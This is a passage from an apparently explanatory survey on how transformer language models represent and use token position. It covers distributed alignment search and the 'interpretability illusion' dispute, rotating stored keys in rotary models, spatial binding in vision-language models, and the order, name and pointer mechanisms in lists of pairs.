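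The researchers then checked whether the model writes along these directions in ordinary runs. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the four heads that suppress the repeated name wrote different amounts along the residual-stream direction for the two name orders. The layer-8 MLP's output barely distinguished the two orders until they patched it.

The residual-stream direction also agrees with one they found without DAS, by calculating which change in the state would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Copying along the calculated direction gave a reduction of 111.5%.

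Finally, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and trained a direction in the resulting hidden state. They kept the real MLP's output and added only the change caused by the patch, so that the random weights would not disrupt the rest of the model. This direction had an even larger effect than the one trained in the real MLP. Since random weights can't have learned anything about names, the effect in the real MLP is poor evidence that training put a position signal there.

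The problem also occurs with 100 directions. The reduction in the MLP was 62%, but it fell to 17% when the researchers separated the readable and unreadable parts and copied both. In the residual stream, the same separation left the effect about as large as before (190% and 200%).

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects that description but reports similar measurements. In its replication, copying along a trained direction in the residual stream produced the intended answer for about 70% of prompts, compared with 4% in the MLP.

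They argue that the test with readable and unreadable parts can reject a good direction. In the small network, $h_3$ carries $x$, but its readable part is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears.

This calculation leaves the readable part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as copying along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, whereas Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one readable direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, although it is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

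They argue more broadly that a direction the model uses may still have an unreadable part, because ordinary inputs also change the model's state in ways that don't affect later layers. The split is therefore weaker evidence than copying the whole state or checking which components write along the direction.

Wu and colleagues also read the MLP direction's result as a failure to find any relevant structure, because it switched only 4.2% of answers. They note that a reduction in logit difference can look large even when no answer changes. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper by pointing out that several components contribute to the answer, so one component can matter without switching the answer alone.

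The replication supports the point that a component with a low switching rate may still contribute. Wu and colleagues found that every head in layer 8 had a switching rate of 0% on its own. But when they trained a direction on all the heads except one, leaving out head 6 or head 10 hurt most. These are the two heads in that layer that Wang and colleagues had identified.

Makelov and colleagues discuss another possible reading of the MLP result. The MLP might contain two real position signals that cancel, and copying along one direction would then expose one of them. They consider this unlikely, partly because the same argument would apply to every MLP between the relevant heads and because random weights give the same result. Even if they are wrong, the −8% from the whole-state patch shows that the MLP's net contribution does not carry the name order to the answer.

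The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The conference version recommends searching in places that all the information at a token must pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking more than the final output.

### Why trained directions beat the whole state

The accepted direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole state (123.6%). This does not necessarily mean that the direction isolates position more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS stayed well ahead of whole-state patching after they corrected the CausalGym position error, and they give a more general explanation for such results.

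Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the receiving state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state. For small changes, copying the whole state has the effect $w^\top \Delta$. Copying along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

The second factor is how much the two runs differ along $d$, and the first is how strongly the output responds to a change along it. If we divide the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to that of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest possible effect lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$:

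$$\max_d e(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w^\top \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\right)$$

This is never smaller than $w^\top \Delta$, and it is larger unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way.

In the small network above, $w = (0, 2, 1)$ and $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. Copying the whole state raises the output from 1 to 5, which is the source run's output. Copying only the best single direction raises it to about 9.3. The MLP case corresponds to a simpler example by Tanyel and Ayvaz, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$. Copying the whole state has no effect there because the output doesn't depend on the component that changed. But copying only the direction halfway between the two vectors changes the output by 0.5, and copying only the direction perpendicular to that one changes it by −0.5.

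Whether a method finds such a direction depends on its training objective. DAS usually rewards a higher probability or logit for the desired answer, and Makelov and colleagues maximised a logit difference. Both objectives keep rewarding a larger effect even after it exceeds the effect of patching the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They patched the final token's state after the last layer, where copying the whole state must reproduce the total effect exactly. With the usual probability-based objective, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 model-task combinations where some direction clearly could. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When they started from the same directions but trained DAS to match the total effect, the typical result was within 3% of it, so changing the objective alone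 removed most of the excess.

Earlier layers showed the same pattern. In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places where the two inputs produced different states. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers allowed for a contribution from another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

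Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Fixing all later attention weights at their values in the receiving run removed 58% of the summed excess, but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. A trained direction can make later tokens attend more to the patched token than a whole-state patch would.

### What a claim about a position direction needs

Researchers who report a position direction should also report the effect of copying the whole state at the same place on the same prompts. If only the trained direction works, as in the MLP, this shows that a patch there can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses position there. If both work and the direction has the larger effect, the extra effect is not further evidence that the model does. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect would remove the incentive to exceed it.

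Testing on new prompts is necessary but doesn't solve this problem, because an excess can generalise to new sentences just as a real signal can. Makelov and colleagues found that a direction trained on only two names worked much better on its training prompts than on others, so a varied training set matters. But Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS still exceeded the total effect on new templates for the indirect-object task with two names, in all 13 models for which they counted this result.

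The researcher also needs evidence that the model writes and reads the direction in ordinary runs. The four suppressing heads and the name movers provide that evidence for the residual-stream direction, and it is more convincing than the 140.7% figure.

Passing all these tests doesn't show what kind of position a direction represents. In Makelov and colleagues' main templates, the two names are always the third and fifth tokens, so swapping them changes the repeated name's position ID, its distance from the second occurrence and its order together. Their training pairs included prompts with four different names, which makes it harder for the direction to rely on particular names but doesn't separate the three kinds of position. Separating them would require prompts in which the distance changes and the order stays the same, as in the "little corner store" example. Testing whether the model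 counts items or only distinguishes an earlier one from a later one requires lists of more than two names.

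## Moving stored words without changing the text

Most of the experiments so far moved a word by changing the text around it. An offset avoids that, but it moves every word and leaves the distances between them the same. In a rotary model, the experimenter can instead run the model on a text and then change the position IDs of a few words in its stored states. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) used this method to test whether a model relies on position to match each of two people to the place where they live.

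A typical text began "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." A question about Bob followed, and the model had to complete "Bob lives in the city of" with "Bangkok". To do this, it had to associate Bob with Thailand, which researchers call binding.

The model could use position to match each name to its country, because the country is the next one after the name. Or earlier layers could add a matching label to the states of "Bob" and "Thailand", and the model could find the country with the same label as the name. Feng and Steinhardt argue for labels, which they call binding IDs. If the model uses only labels, the answer should stay the same when the stored names or countries change places.

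### Rotating a stored key

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of every token it has read, so that later tokens can attend to them. In a rotary model, the key of a token with position ID $n$ is $R(n\theta)\,W_K h$, where $h$ is the token's state as it enters the layer and $W_K$ is the head's key matrix. To move the key to position $n^*$, the experimenter rotates it by the difference:

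$$R\big((n^*-n)\theta\big)\,R(n\theta)\,W_K h = R(n^*\theta)\,W_K h$$

The result is the key the layer would have computed from the same state at position $n^*$. Each layer rotates its own keys, so the experimenter repeats the edit in every layer. The values need no change because the model never rotates them.

In this example, one pair of dimensions turns by 10° per position. The key is at position 3, the query is at position 10, and both vectors are (1, 0) before rotation.

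| | Angle of the key | Stored key | Angle of the query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key at position 3 | 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | 100° | cos 70° = 0.34 |
| Key moved to position 7 | 70° | (0.34, 0.94) | 100° | cos 30° = 0.87 |

Rotating the stored key by another 40° raises this pair's contribution to the attention score from 0.34 to 0.87. The word and its value don't change.

A real head sums many such pairs, and the same move affects them differently. In the standard scheme, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*). With the vectors above, the fastest pair's contribution would fall from 0.75 to −0.99, while the slowest pair's would change by less than a millionth.

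A learned position table doesn't allow this edit. In GPT-2, every layer works on a mixture of the word's vector and its position row $p_n$. Suppose a toy layer sets negative numbers to zero, and moving a word from position 3 to position 7 replaces $p_3 = 1$ with $p_7 = -2$. The layer's output falls from 2 to 0 for a word with the value 1, and from 5 to 2 for a word with the value 4. The two words need different corrections, −2 and −3, so no single correction moves every stored state. The experimenter would have to run the word through the model again with its new position ID, which would change its content as well as its position.

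The edit also directly affects fewer layers in some newer models. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) lists SmolLM3 and Command R7B among models that leave out rotation in some layers, where changing a word's position ID has no direct effect. In Command R7B, these are the layers that attend over the whole text.

### Moving two names past each other

If every word and full stop takes one token and we count from the start of the first sentence, the four important words have these IDs:

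| Condition | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Names swapped | **9** | **0** | 7 | 16 |
| Countries swapped | 0 | 9 | **16** | **7** |

With the names swapped, the next country after "Bob" is France, so a model that binds by position alone should answer "Paris" for Bob and "Bangkok" for Alice. Swapping the countries instead leads to the same prediction.

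Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names gradually. When Alice's ID was $x$, Bob's was $9 - x$ in this numbering, so the names approached each other, crossed and ended in each other's places. They had found that the token after a name also carries information about the binding, so they moved that token with the name. They then did the same with the countries. At each step, they measured the average log-probability of the possible answers across 100 texts.

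In LLaMA-30B, swapping the names changed almost nothing. Swapping the countries changed the log-probabilities slightly, as part of a gradual trend over the whole range of moves. Neither swap produced the complete exchange of answers that binding by position predicts.

This result matters mainly if the model uses these stored states to answer the question, and another experiment shows that it does. From 500 samples, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the second country's state and the first's. They added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for questions about the second. The same edit on the names reduced accuracy to 0% and 1%. Editing both names and countries restored it to at least 97%, as expected if the two edits cancel out. Random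 vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

### Whether the drift is a bias

A country with a later ID, closer to the question, always became a more likely answer, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt call this a position-dependent bias and do not count it as evidence that position carries the binding.

Rotary attention may favour nearby tokens, which would help whichever country is closer to the question. Su and colleagues presented this decline in attention with distance as a useful property of their scheme. But Barbero and colleagues point out that the decline depends on the query and key already pointing in similar directions. If they don't, their dot product can grow with distance. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets the most attention when it is exactly that far away. For random queries and keys, the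 average dot product is zero at every distance.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a mild decline with distance for rotary positions, but finds that the causal mask counteracts it over several layers by giving early tokens more influence. Moving a stored key does not change the mask, so only the rotary part could cause the drift here. The direction of the drift fits this decline, but Feng and Steinhardt leave open whether the rotation speeds would also predict the drift's size.

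Their second reason is that two corrections can recover the right answer without using any knowledge of it. One subtracts each answer's average log-probability over both questions. Here are invented log-probabilities after France has moved closer to the question:

| Question about | Paris | Bangkok | Paris, corrected | Bangkok, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.2 | −2.0 | **+0.4** | −0.4 |
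| Bob | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | **+0.4** |
| Average | −0.6 | −1.6 | | |

Without the correction, "Paris" is the top answer to both questions. The correction removes this general preference for Paris, so each question gets the right answer. In practice, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted medians over all their texts and questions.

The other correction gives both countries the same position ID. Both then get the same rotation, so a correct answer must come from the content of the stored states.

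The first correction would detect a complete exchange of answers but could miss a smaller contribution from position. In the table, Paris leads Bangkok by 1.8 when the question is about Alice and by 0.2 when it is about Bob. The difference between these leads, 1.6, measures how strongly the answer depends on the person, because a general preference for Paris adds the same amount to both leads and cancels out. If the difference had been 3.2 before the move, position would have accounted for half of the binding, yet the corrected accuracy would still be 100%. Comparing the difference before and after the move is therefore a better test than comparing accuracies.

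Whether the drift should be called "bias" also depends on the research question. It is a nuisance in a study of binding, but it is also an effect of position on the model's answers, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model uses position at all should report it as a result.

### What the swap leaves in place

Feng and Steinhardt left all the other stored states unchanged. When the model first read "Thailand", it could attend to "Bob" seven tokens earlier, and it may have used that distance to give the two words matching labels. The swap came after this step, so the experiment tests how the model uses the stored states to answer a question, not how it formed the binding.

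To test that earlier step, an experimenter could swap the names' position IDs before the first layer and let the model recompute every state. The causal mask would still limit this test. It depends on each token's column in the tensor, so "France" could not attend to "Bob" even if Bob's position ID were lower.

The gradual moves also make words share position IDs, which no text could produce. After four steps, "Alice" has ID 4, the same as "capital", and "Bob" has ID 5, the same as both "city" and the "lives" that moved with Alice. A rotary model can process shared IDs without an error, but they never occurred in its training, so an odd result could come from the unusual input. The complete swap is safer because the moved words exchange IDs, so every ID is still unique. Giving both countries the same ID, as in the second correction, creates a shared ID again.

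The most serious limitation is that rotating a key changes nothing else in the stored state. The state for "Bob" was still computed with another name and another country earlier in the text. If earlier layers recorded this order, the information remains after the swap.

*PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a stored state depends on the text before it. The paper uses the same rotation to reuse stored keys when a program edits the middle of a long prompt, which may move the unchanged words after the edit to new positions. In three models, the rotated keys just after the edit had a cosine similarity of 0.90–0.94 with keys computed from scratch, rising to 0.994–0.997 at the far end of the text. The similarity for values, which need no rotation, rose from 0.68–0.75 to 0.97–0.99. These differences come from the change in wording, so they don't measure traces of position, but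 they confirm that rotation alone does not turn an old state into the one the model would compute in the new context.

The vector that reversed the answers in LLaMA-30B has the same ambiguity. It is the average difference between the activations for a second country and a first one, so it includes anything that earlier layers recorded about being second. The model could therefore be finding the country by its stored order index, a mechanism that Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) describe in *Mixing Mechanisms*. The result rules out the narrower explanation that the model pairs names with countries mainly by the rotation angles of their keys when it answers the question.

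### Long histories respond more strongly

The same edit can have a large effect in other settings. Hong and Zhang (2026) applied it to long conversation histories in *Compression Does Not End at Selection*. A program had discarded most of the stored tokens to save memory, and the remaining tokens kept their original position IDs, which had large gaps between them. Hong and Zhang rotated the keys to close the gaps and left the values unchanged.

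They tested Qwen2-7B on 500 questions, with up to 8,192 stored tokens for each:

| IDs of the stored history | IDs of the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 26.4% |
| Gaps closed | Original | 8.4% |
| Gaps closed | Directly after the history | 36.2% |
| Original plus 2,048 | Original plus 2,048 | 27.2% |
| Original | Original plus 2,048 | 27.2% |

Closing the gaps in the position IDs helped only if the question's IDs shifted too. Otherwise the question stayed at its old position, far beyond the end of the shortened history. As a control, adding 2,048 to every ID changed the result by 0.8 points, presumably because of rounding error.

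The order of the stored tokens also mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, on 200 questions, closing the gaps raised accuracy over the original IDs by 14.5 percentage points when the tokens kept their original order, and by an average of 7.5 points when they were put in random order. Hong and Zhang suggest that the original order helps the model relate facts to later updates. A random order can also separate the tokens of a single phrase, but the original order did better than an exact reversal too, which keeps neighboring tokens together.

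These results are compatible with the ones from LLaMA-30B. Feng and Steinhardt moved two short pieces of text past each other, by nine positions in the example, and checked only whether the pairing changed. Hong and Zhang moved thousands of keys, often over much longer distances, and measured whether the model answered correctly. But Hong and Zhang's results show that a small effect in one short task is weak evidence that the rotary positions of stored words don't matter in general.

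### Swapping whole keys in number sequences

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar edit on sequences of numbers. No number occurs twice in a sequence, but the differences between neighbouring numbers begin to repeat partway through. In one example, the early numbers include 411, 417, 409, with differences of +6 and −8. The sequence ends with 444, 450, a difference of +6. The earlier +6 was followed by −8, so the next number should be 442.

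Llama 3.1 8B did well on this task, and patching suggested that it retrieves the −8 from token 27, where 409 appears. To test whether the model finds that token by the difference stored there or by its position, the researchers swapped the keys of tokens 25 and 27 from a chosen layer onwards and held the values fixed. If the swap completely redirected the model, it would retrieve +6 from token 25 and output 456.

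On 100 sequences that the model had continued correctly, the swap made the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely, but the right answer remained the more likely of the two. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that position contributes to the search but that the model relies more on the difference itself.

The experiment can't separate these two cues, because the swapped keys had already been through rotation. Each swapped key is $R(n\theta)\,W_K h$, so its content moved along with its angle. These are the predicted answers if the model relies on only one of the two:

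| What moves between tokens 25 and 27 | If the model searches by content | If it searches by position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 442 | 442 |
| The whole key | 456 | 456 |
| The rotation angle only | 442 | 456 |
| The content of the key only | 456 | 442 |

Moving the whole key gives the same prediction for both. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to move only the angle, as Feng and Steinhardt did, or only the content. Even then, swapping the angles hardly affects the slowly rotating pairs, because the two tokens are only two positions apart.

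Since both explanations predict 456, neither explains why the right answer leads. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the value at token 27 also contains the information that its difference follows the last one observed. Alternatively, the model may have copied the necessary information to other tokens in layers before the swap.

### Moving an object in an image

Moving too few tokens can also hide an effect of position. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. In a vision-language model, a separate network called the vision encoder turns an image into a grid of tokens, which a language model then processes together with the text.

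In the simplest task, the receiving image contains a red, a green and a blue square from left to right. The question asks for the colour to the left of the green square, and the answer is "red". The source image has the squares in the order blue, green, red. The researchers copied the tokens of the red square on the right of the source image over those of the red square on the left of the receiving image. They also copied the tokens of the blue square on the left of the source image over those of the blue square on the right of the receiving image.

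After the patch, every place in the grid contained the same colour as before, but the vision encoder had computed the red square's states when that square was on the right. This is almost the reverse of the LLaMA-30B experiment, which changed the rotation and kept the stored content, because here the place in the token array stayed fixed and content from another place replaced what was there. If the language model relies on position information in that content, it should now answer "blue".

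In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying only the tokens of the squares did not reliably change the answer. When the researchers also copied the strip of background around each square, the answer switched to "blue". This happened both when they patched the image tokens entering the language model and when they patched its states up to layer 24. Including the strip means copying many more tokens, which disturbs the model more, but damage alone would not explain a consistent switch to the colour on the opposite side.

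The background matters because the vision encoder spreads position information over it. Cui and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell whether a square was on the left, in the middle or on the right from the square's tokens. When they applied the probe to the background, it gave the same label to the tokens above and below each square. An experimenter who had moved only the squares could have concluded that the model doesn't use the stored positions. Feng and Steinhardt dealt with a smaller version of this problem when they moved the token after each name.

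The image encoder in Qwen2-VL-7B receives position only through rotation, so its states contain no position vector at the start. A probe for position was right 29% of the time on these starting states, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 91% after five layers and 100% after ten. Rotary attention had written position into the content of the states, so changing the rotation later cannot remove it. Similar traces also occur in rotary language models.

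The strip result held in most of the models, with some exceptions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, copying the image tokens before the language model had no effect, but patching them from the language model's layer 1 onwards had one. This model also feeds information from the vision encoder directly into those early layers. In Pixtral-12B, strips changed the answer only in layers 8 to 17, which suggests that its language model largely computes the order itself.

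Other language models can also supply the position when the encoder doesn't. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's order information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square that had appeared alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. Moving only the squares' tokens now switched the answer in layers 11 to 20. The number of tokens an experimenter needs to move therefore depends on which part of the model supplies the position.

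They also tested whether the copied information was a place in the image or a rank among the squares. Suppose the receiving image has red, green and blue squares in columns 3, 4 and 5, and the question asks for the rightmost one. The source image has blue, green and red squares in columns 1, 2 and 3. Copying the red and blue strips gives these combinations:

| Square | Column before | Rank before | Column after | Rank after |
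|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | first | 3 | **third** |
| Green | 4 | second | 4 | second |
| Blue | 5 | third | **1** | **first** |

The original answer is "blue". A model that uses rank should switch to "red", and one that uses columns should switch to "green". When the order information came from the vision encoder, both new answers received substantial probability, except for vertical arrangements in Gemma-3-4B, where the patch did not change the answer. When the researchers removed the encoder's order information and patched what the language model had computed itself, the models gave the rank-based answer almost exclusively.

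## Telling order apart from names in lists of pairs

A model that has read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" can answer "What does Tim love?" in at least three ways. It could use the order index of Tim's pair, which is fourth, and retrieve the fourth thing loved. It could search for the word stored with the name "Tim". Or it could follow a pointer, a marker from an earlier layer that leads straight to "tea". All three give the right answer, so we can't tell from the answer which one the model uses.

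Crossing name order with the names themselves separated order from name in GPT-2 small. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger applied the same idea to longer lists, choosing source prompts for which each explanation predicts a different answer:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim | tea |
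| Source prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann | pie |

They save the state at the last token of the source prompt and copy it over the state at the last token of the receiving prompt. The later layers then look for an answer in the receiving list, but with information about the source question:

| What the model uses from the copied state | Where this leads in the receiving list | Answer |
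|---|---|---|
| Order index 2 | second pair | jam |
| The name "Ann" | first pair | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | third pair | pie |
| Nothing | fourth pair, as before | tea |

The causal mask makes a pointer useful for the reverse question, "Who loves tea?" The model computes the state at "Tim" before it reads "tea", so that state can't record what Tim loves, and a search for a name stored with "tea" would fail. The state at "tea" comes later and can hold a pointer to "Tim". When the question mentions "tea" again, the model can retrieve the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follow it back to "Tim".

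### Why changing one pair is not enough

Suppose the source prompt uses the same list as the receiving prompt and only asks about Joe instead of Tim. The order index, the name and the pointer would all produce the answer "jam", so the patch can't distinguish them.

Changing one pair as well doesn't solve this. If the source list has "Max loves cod" in place of "Joe loves jam" and the question is about Max, the order index still picks out "jam" in the receiving list. The name and the pointer pick out nothing, because neither "Max" nor "cod" is in that list. An answer of "jam" would therefore show that the model can use the order index when the the other two give no answer, but not that it normally relies on it.

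The same thing happens with any single changed pair, as long as no word occurs twice in a list. The other pairs already contain the rest of the list's words, so the changed pair can contain only its old words or new ones. Its name and object then point either to the same pair as the order index or to no pair.

Exchanging two whole pairs works better. If the source list begins "Joe loves jam, Ann loves ale" and the question is about Ann, the order index leads to "jam", while the name and the pointer both lead to "ale". *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses this design with only two pairs. Both prompts ask about the same name and have the same right answer, so we can identify a head that carries the order index because patching it switches the answer to the other pair's word. If the answer doesn't change, the head might carry the name, a pointer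 or nothing relevant.

To distinguish all three explanations from each other and from "no effect" in a single comparison, each of the four must correspond to a different answer. This requires at least four pairs, and the source list must also combine words from different pairs, as "Ann loves pie" does.

### What happens with twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They used ten tasks, testing all nine models on two of them and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. One task lists objects in boxes. The other nine use groups of three words, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", with a question about one of the three.

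Most of the experiments used lists of 20 groups. The order index, the name and the pointer could each lead to any group in the list. For each model, the researchers patched the state at the last token, using the last layer before that state began to contain the answer itself. They copied the whole state, so the results don't depend on a trained direction.

When the order index pointed to the first or last group, it almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle of the list, the model gave the answer predicted by the order index only about 20% of the time, which is still four times the rate for picking one of 20 groups at random. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group the order index pointed to. If the copied index was 10, for example, the model might give the word from the ninth or eleventh group. The 20% figure counts only exact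 matches, so it understates how much the order index matters.

The model used the name, the pointer or both to supply the missing information, and the causal mask largely explains which it used. When the answer was the last word of a group, the model mostly used the name, because the state at the last word can include information about the words before it. It used the pointer for the first word and both for the middle word.

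In an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same group. When the researchers made the order index agree with whichever of the other two was in use, Gemma-2-2B consistently chose the group they agreed on, even in the middle of the list. This explains how a model that tracks order only imprecisely can still answer correctly.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, repeated the test of the order index in Gemma-2-2B with ten groups. They counted two prompts as interchangeable if patching in both directions gave the answers that the order index predicts. Of all prompt pairs, 24% passed, compared with 81% of pairs among prompts that asked about the first three groups or the last one. The order index is therefore quite accurate for part of the data, which a single average would hide.

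### The mixture formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in a formula that predicts the logit $Y_i$ of the answer from group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_o\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid o,\, \sigma(o)^2\big) + w_m[m]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=m\} + w_r[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=r\}$$

$o$, $m$ and $r$ are the groups that the order index, the name and the pointer lead to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $o$, so it also raises the logits of nearby groups. Its width $\sigma(o)$ is a quadratic function of $o$, so the curve can be wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. Each of the other terms adds a weight to only one group's logit, because $\mathbf{1}\{i=m\}$ is 1 when $i=m$ and 0 otherwise.

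For the four-pair example, $o=2$, $m=1$ and $r=3$. With invented weights of 5, 2 and 0.5, and a width of 1, the formula gives:

| Answer | From order | From name | From pointer | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1.21 | 2 | 0 | 3.21 | 64% |
| jam | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 19% |
| pie | 1.21 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.71 | 14% |
| tea | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 3% |

The order index raises "jam" most, but it also raises "ale", and the name then puts "ale" ahead. If a researcher recorded only the most likely answer, the order index would seem to have no effect.

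To fit the weights, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of $o$, $m$ and $r$ and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and tested it on others. The score is 1 if the predicted and measured probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

| Explanation | First word asked for | Middle word | Last word |
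|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Order only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Order only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Name and pointer only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The exact order-only explanation averages 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. It scores badly because it gives one group a probability of 100%. If the model gives that group 20%, the score is 0.39, regardless of how the model divides the rest.

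Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 somewhat understates the role of order, though, because the exact version has nothing to fit, while the full formula has 44 adjustable numbers for a list of 20. Replacing the exact index with a bell curve raises the average to about 0.76. So more than half of the improvement comes from allowing the order index to be imprecise, and the rest comes from adding the name and the pointer.

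The full formula fits about as well in Qwen2.5-7B (0.92 to 0.95 on two tasks). It is still a simplification because it adds three effects that influence one another in the model. For instance, the name's effect is stronger when it leads to a group near the order index and weaker when it leads to a group near the pointer.

### A pointer or the answer itself

In the four-pair example, "pie" is both the word the pointer leads to and the answer to the source prompt, so a patch that copied the finished answer would also give "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore made a second set of source prompts whose answers do not occur in the receiving list.

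Suppose the receiving list is the same as before, but the question is about Ann, so the answer is "ale". The source prompt has the same question, with the list "Joe loves ale, Ann loves cod, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea". If the copied state contains the answer, the model should now output "cod". If it contains a pointer to "cod", the pointer has no target in the receiving list.

Patching at the layer used in the main experiments did not make Gemma-2-2B give the new word, but patching one layer later did. The earlier state therefore seems to contain a pointer, which the model turns into an answer in the next layer. The later patch also rules out the possibility that the model avoids words that aren't in its text.

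Blocking attention supported the same conclusion. When the last token couldn't attend to the word the pointer led to, the pointer stopped working at the earlier layer. One layer later, the block made no difference because the model had already retrieved the word.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) had used new words in a similar way to separate the order index from the answer. In each of its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example, the receiving story contains beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". The source story reverses the characters and containers and has new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink in that story. Patching Llama-3-70B at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the receiving story. After layer 56, the same patch gave "tea". Since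 "beer" is the answer to neither prompt, the patch at layers 34 to 52 can't have copied an answer.

However, a source prompt made entirely of new words would make order look like the model's only method. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the words that the name or the pointer would lead to, so that these had no match in the receiving list, the model relied on the order index instead, and its answers were again scattered around that index.

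### More pairs or more tokens

As the number of groups rose from 3 to 20, the order index became less reliable in the middle of the list. Adding groups also made the text longer, so this could have been an effect of length.

To separate the number of groups from the number of tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler text to lists of 3 to 19 groups until they had as many tokens as a list of 20. The padded lists gave nearly the same results as the unpadded ones. If the number of tokens were the cause, a padded list of three should have behaved like a list of 20. At these lengths, the number of groups therefore matters much more than the number of tokens.

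The filler consisted of sentences such as "this is a known fact". The model attends to these sentences but not to masked pad tokens, so the filler tests the effect of processing more text. The filler must not mention people or objects that the model might track, because that would increase the number of items as well as the length.

In another experiment, the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups. Gemma-2-2B behaved much as before even when the text was ten times as long. With still more filler, the name had less effect, and the order index had slightly more effect but became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, hardly any order information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

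Very long texts therefore blur the order index, even when the number of groups stays the same. This experiment can't show why, because filler raises the position IDs of later words, increases the distances between groups and gives the model more tokens to attend to, all at the same time.

### Order index or distance in tokens

Even with a fixed number of groups, order and distance can be hard to separate. If every statement in a list has the same length, the second statement is always the same number of tokens before the question. A state that seems to encode "second" could instead encode that distance.

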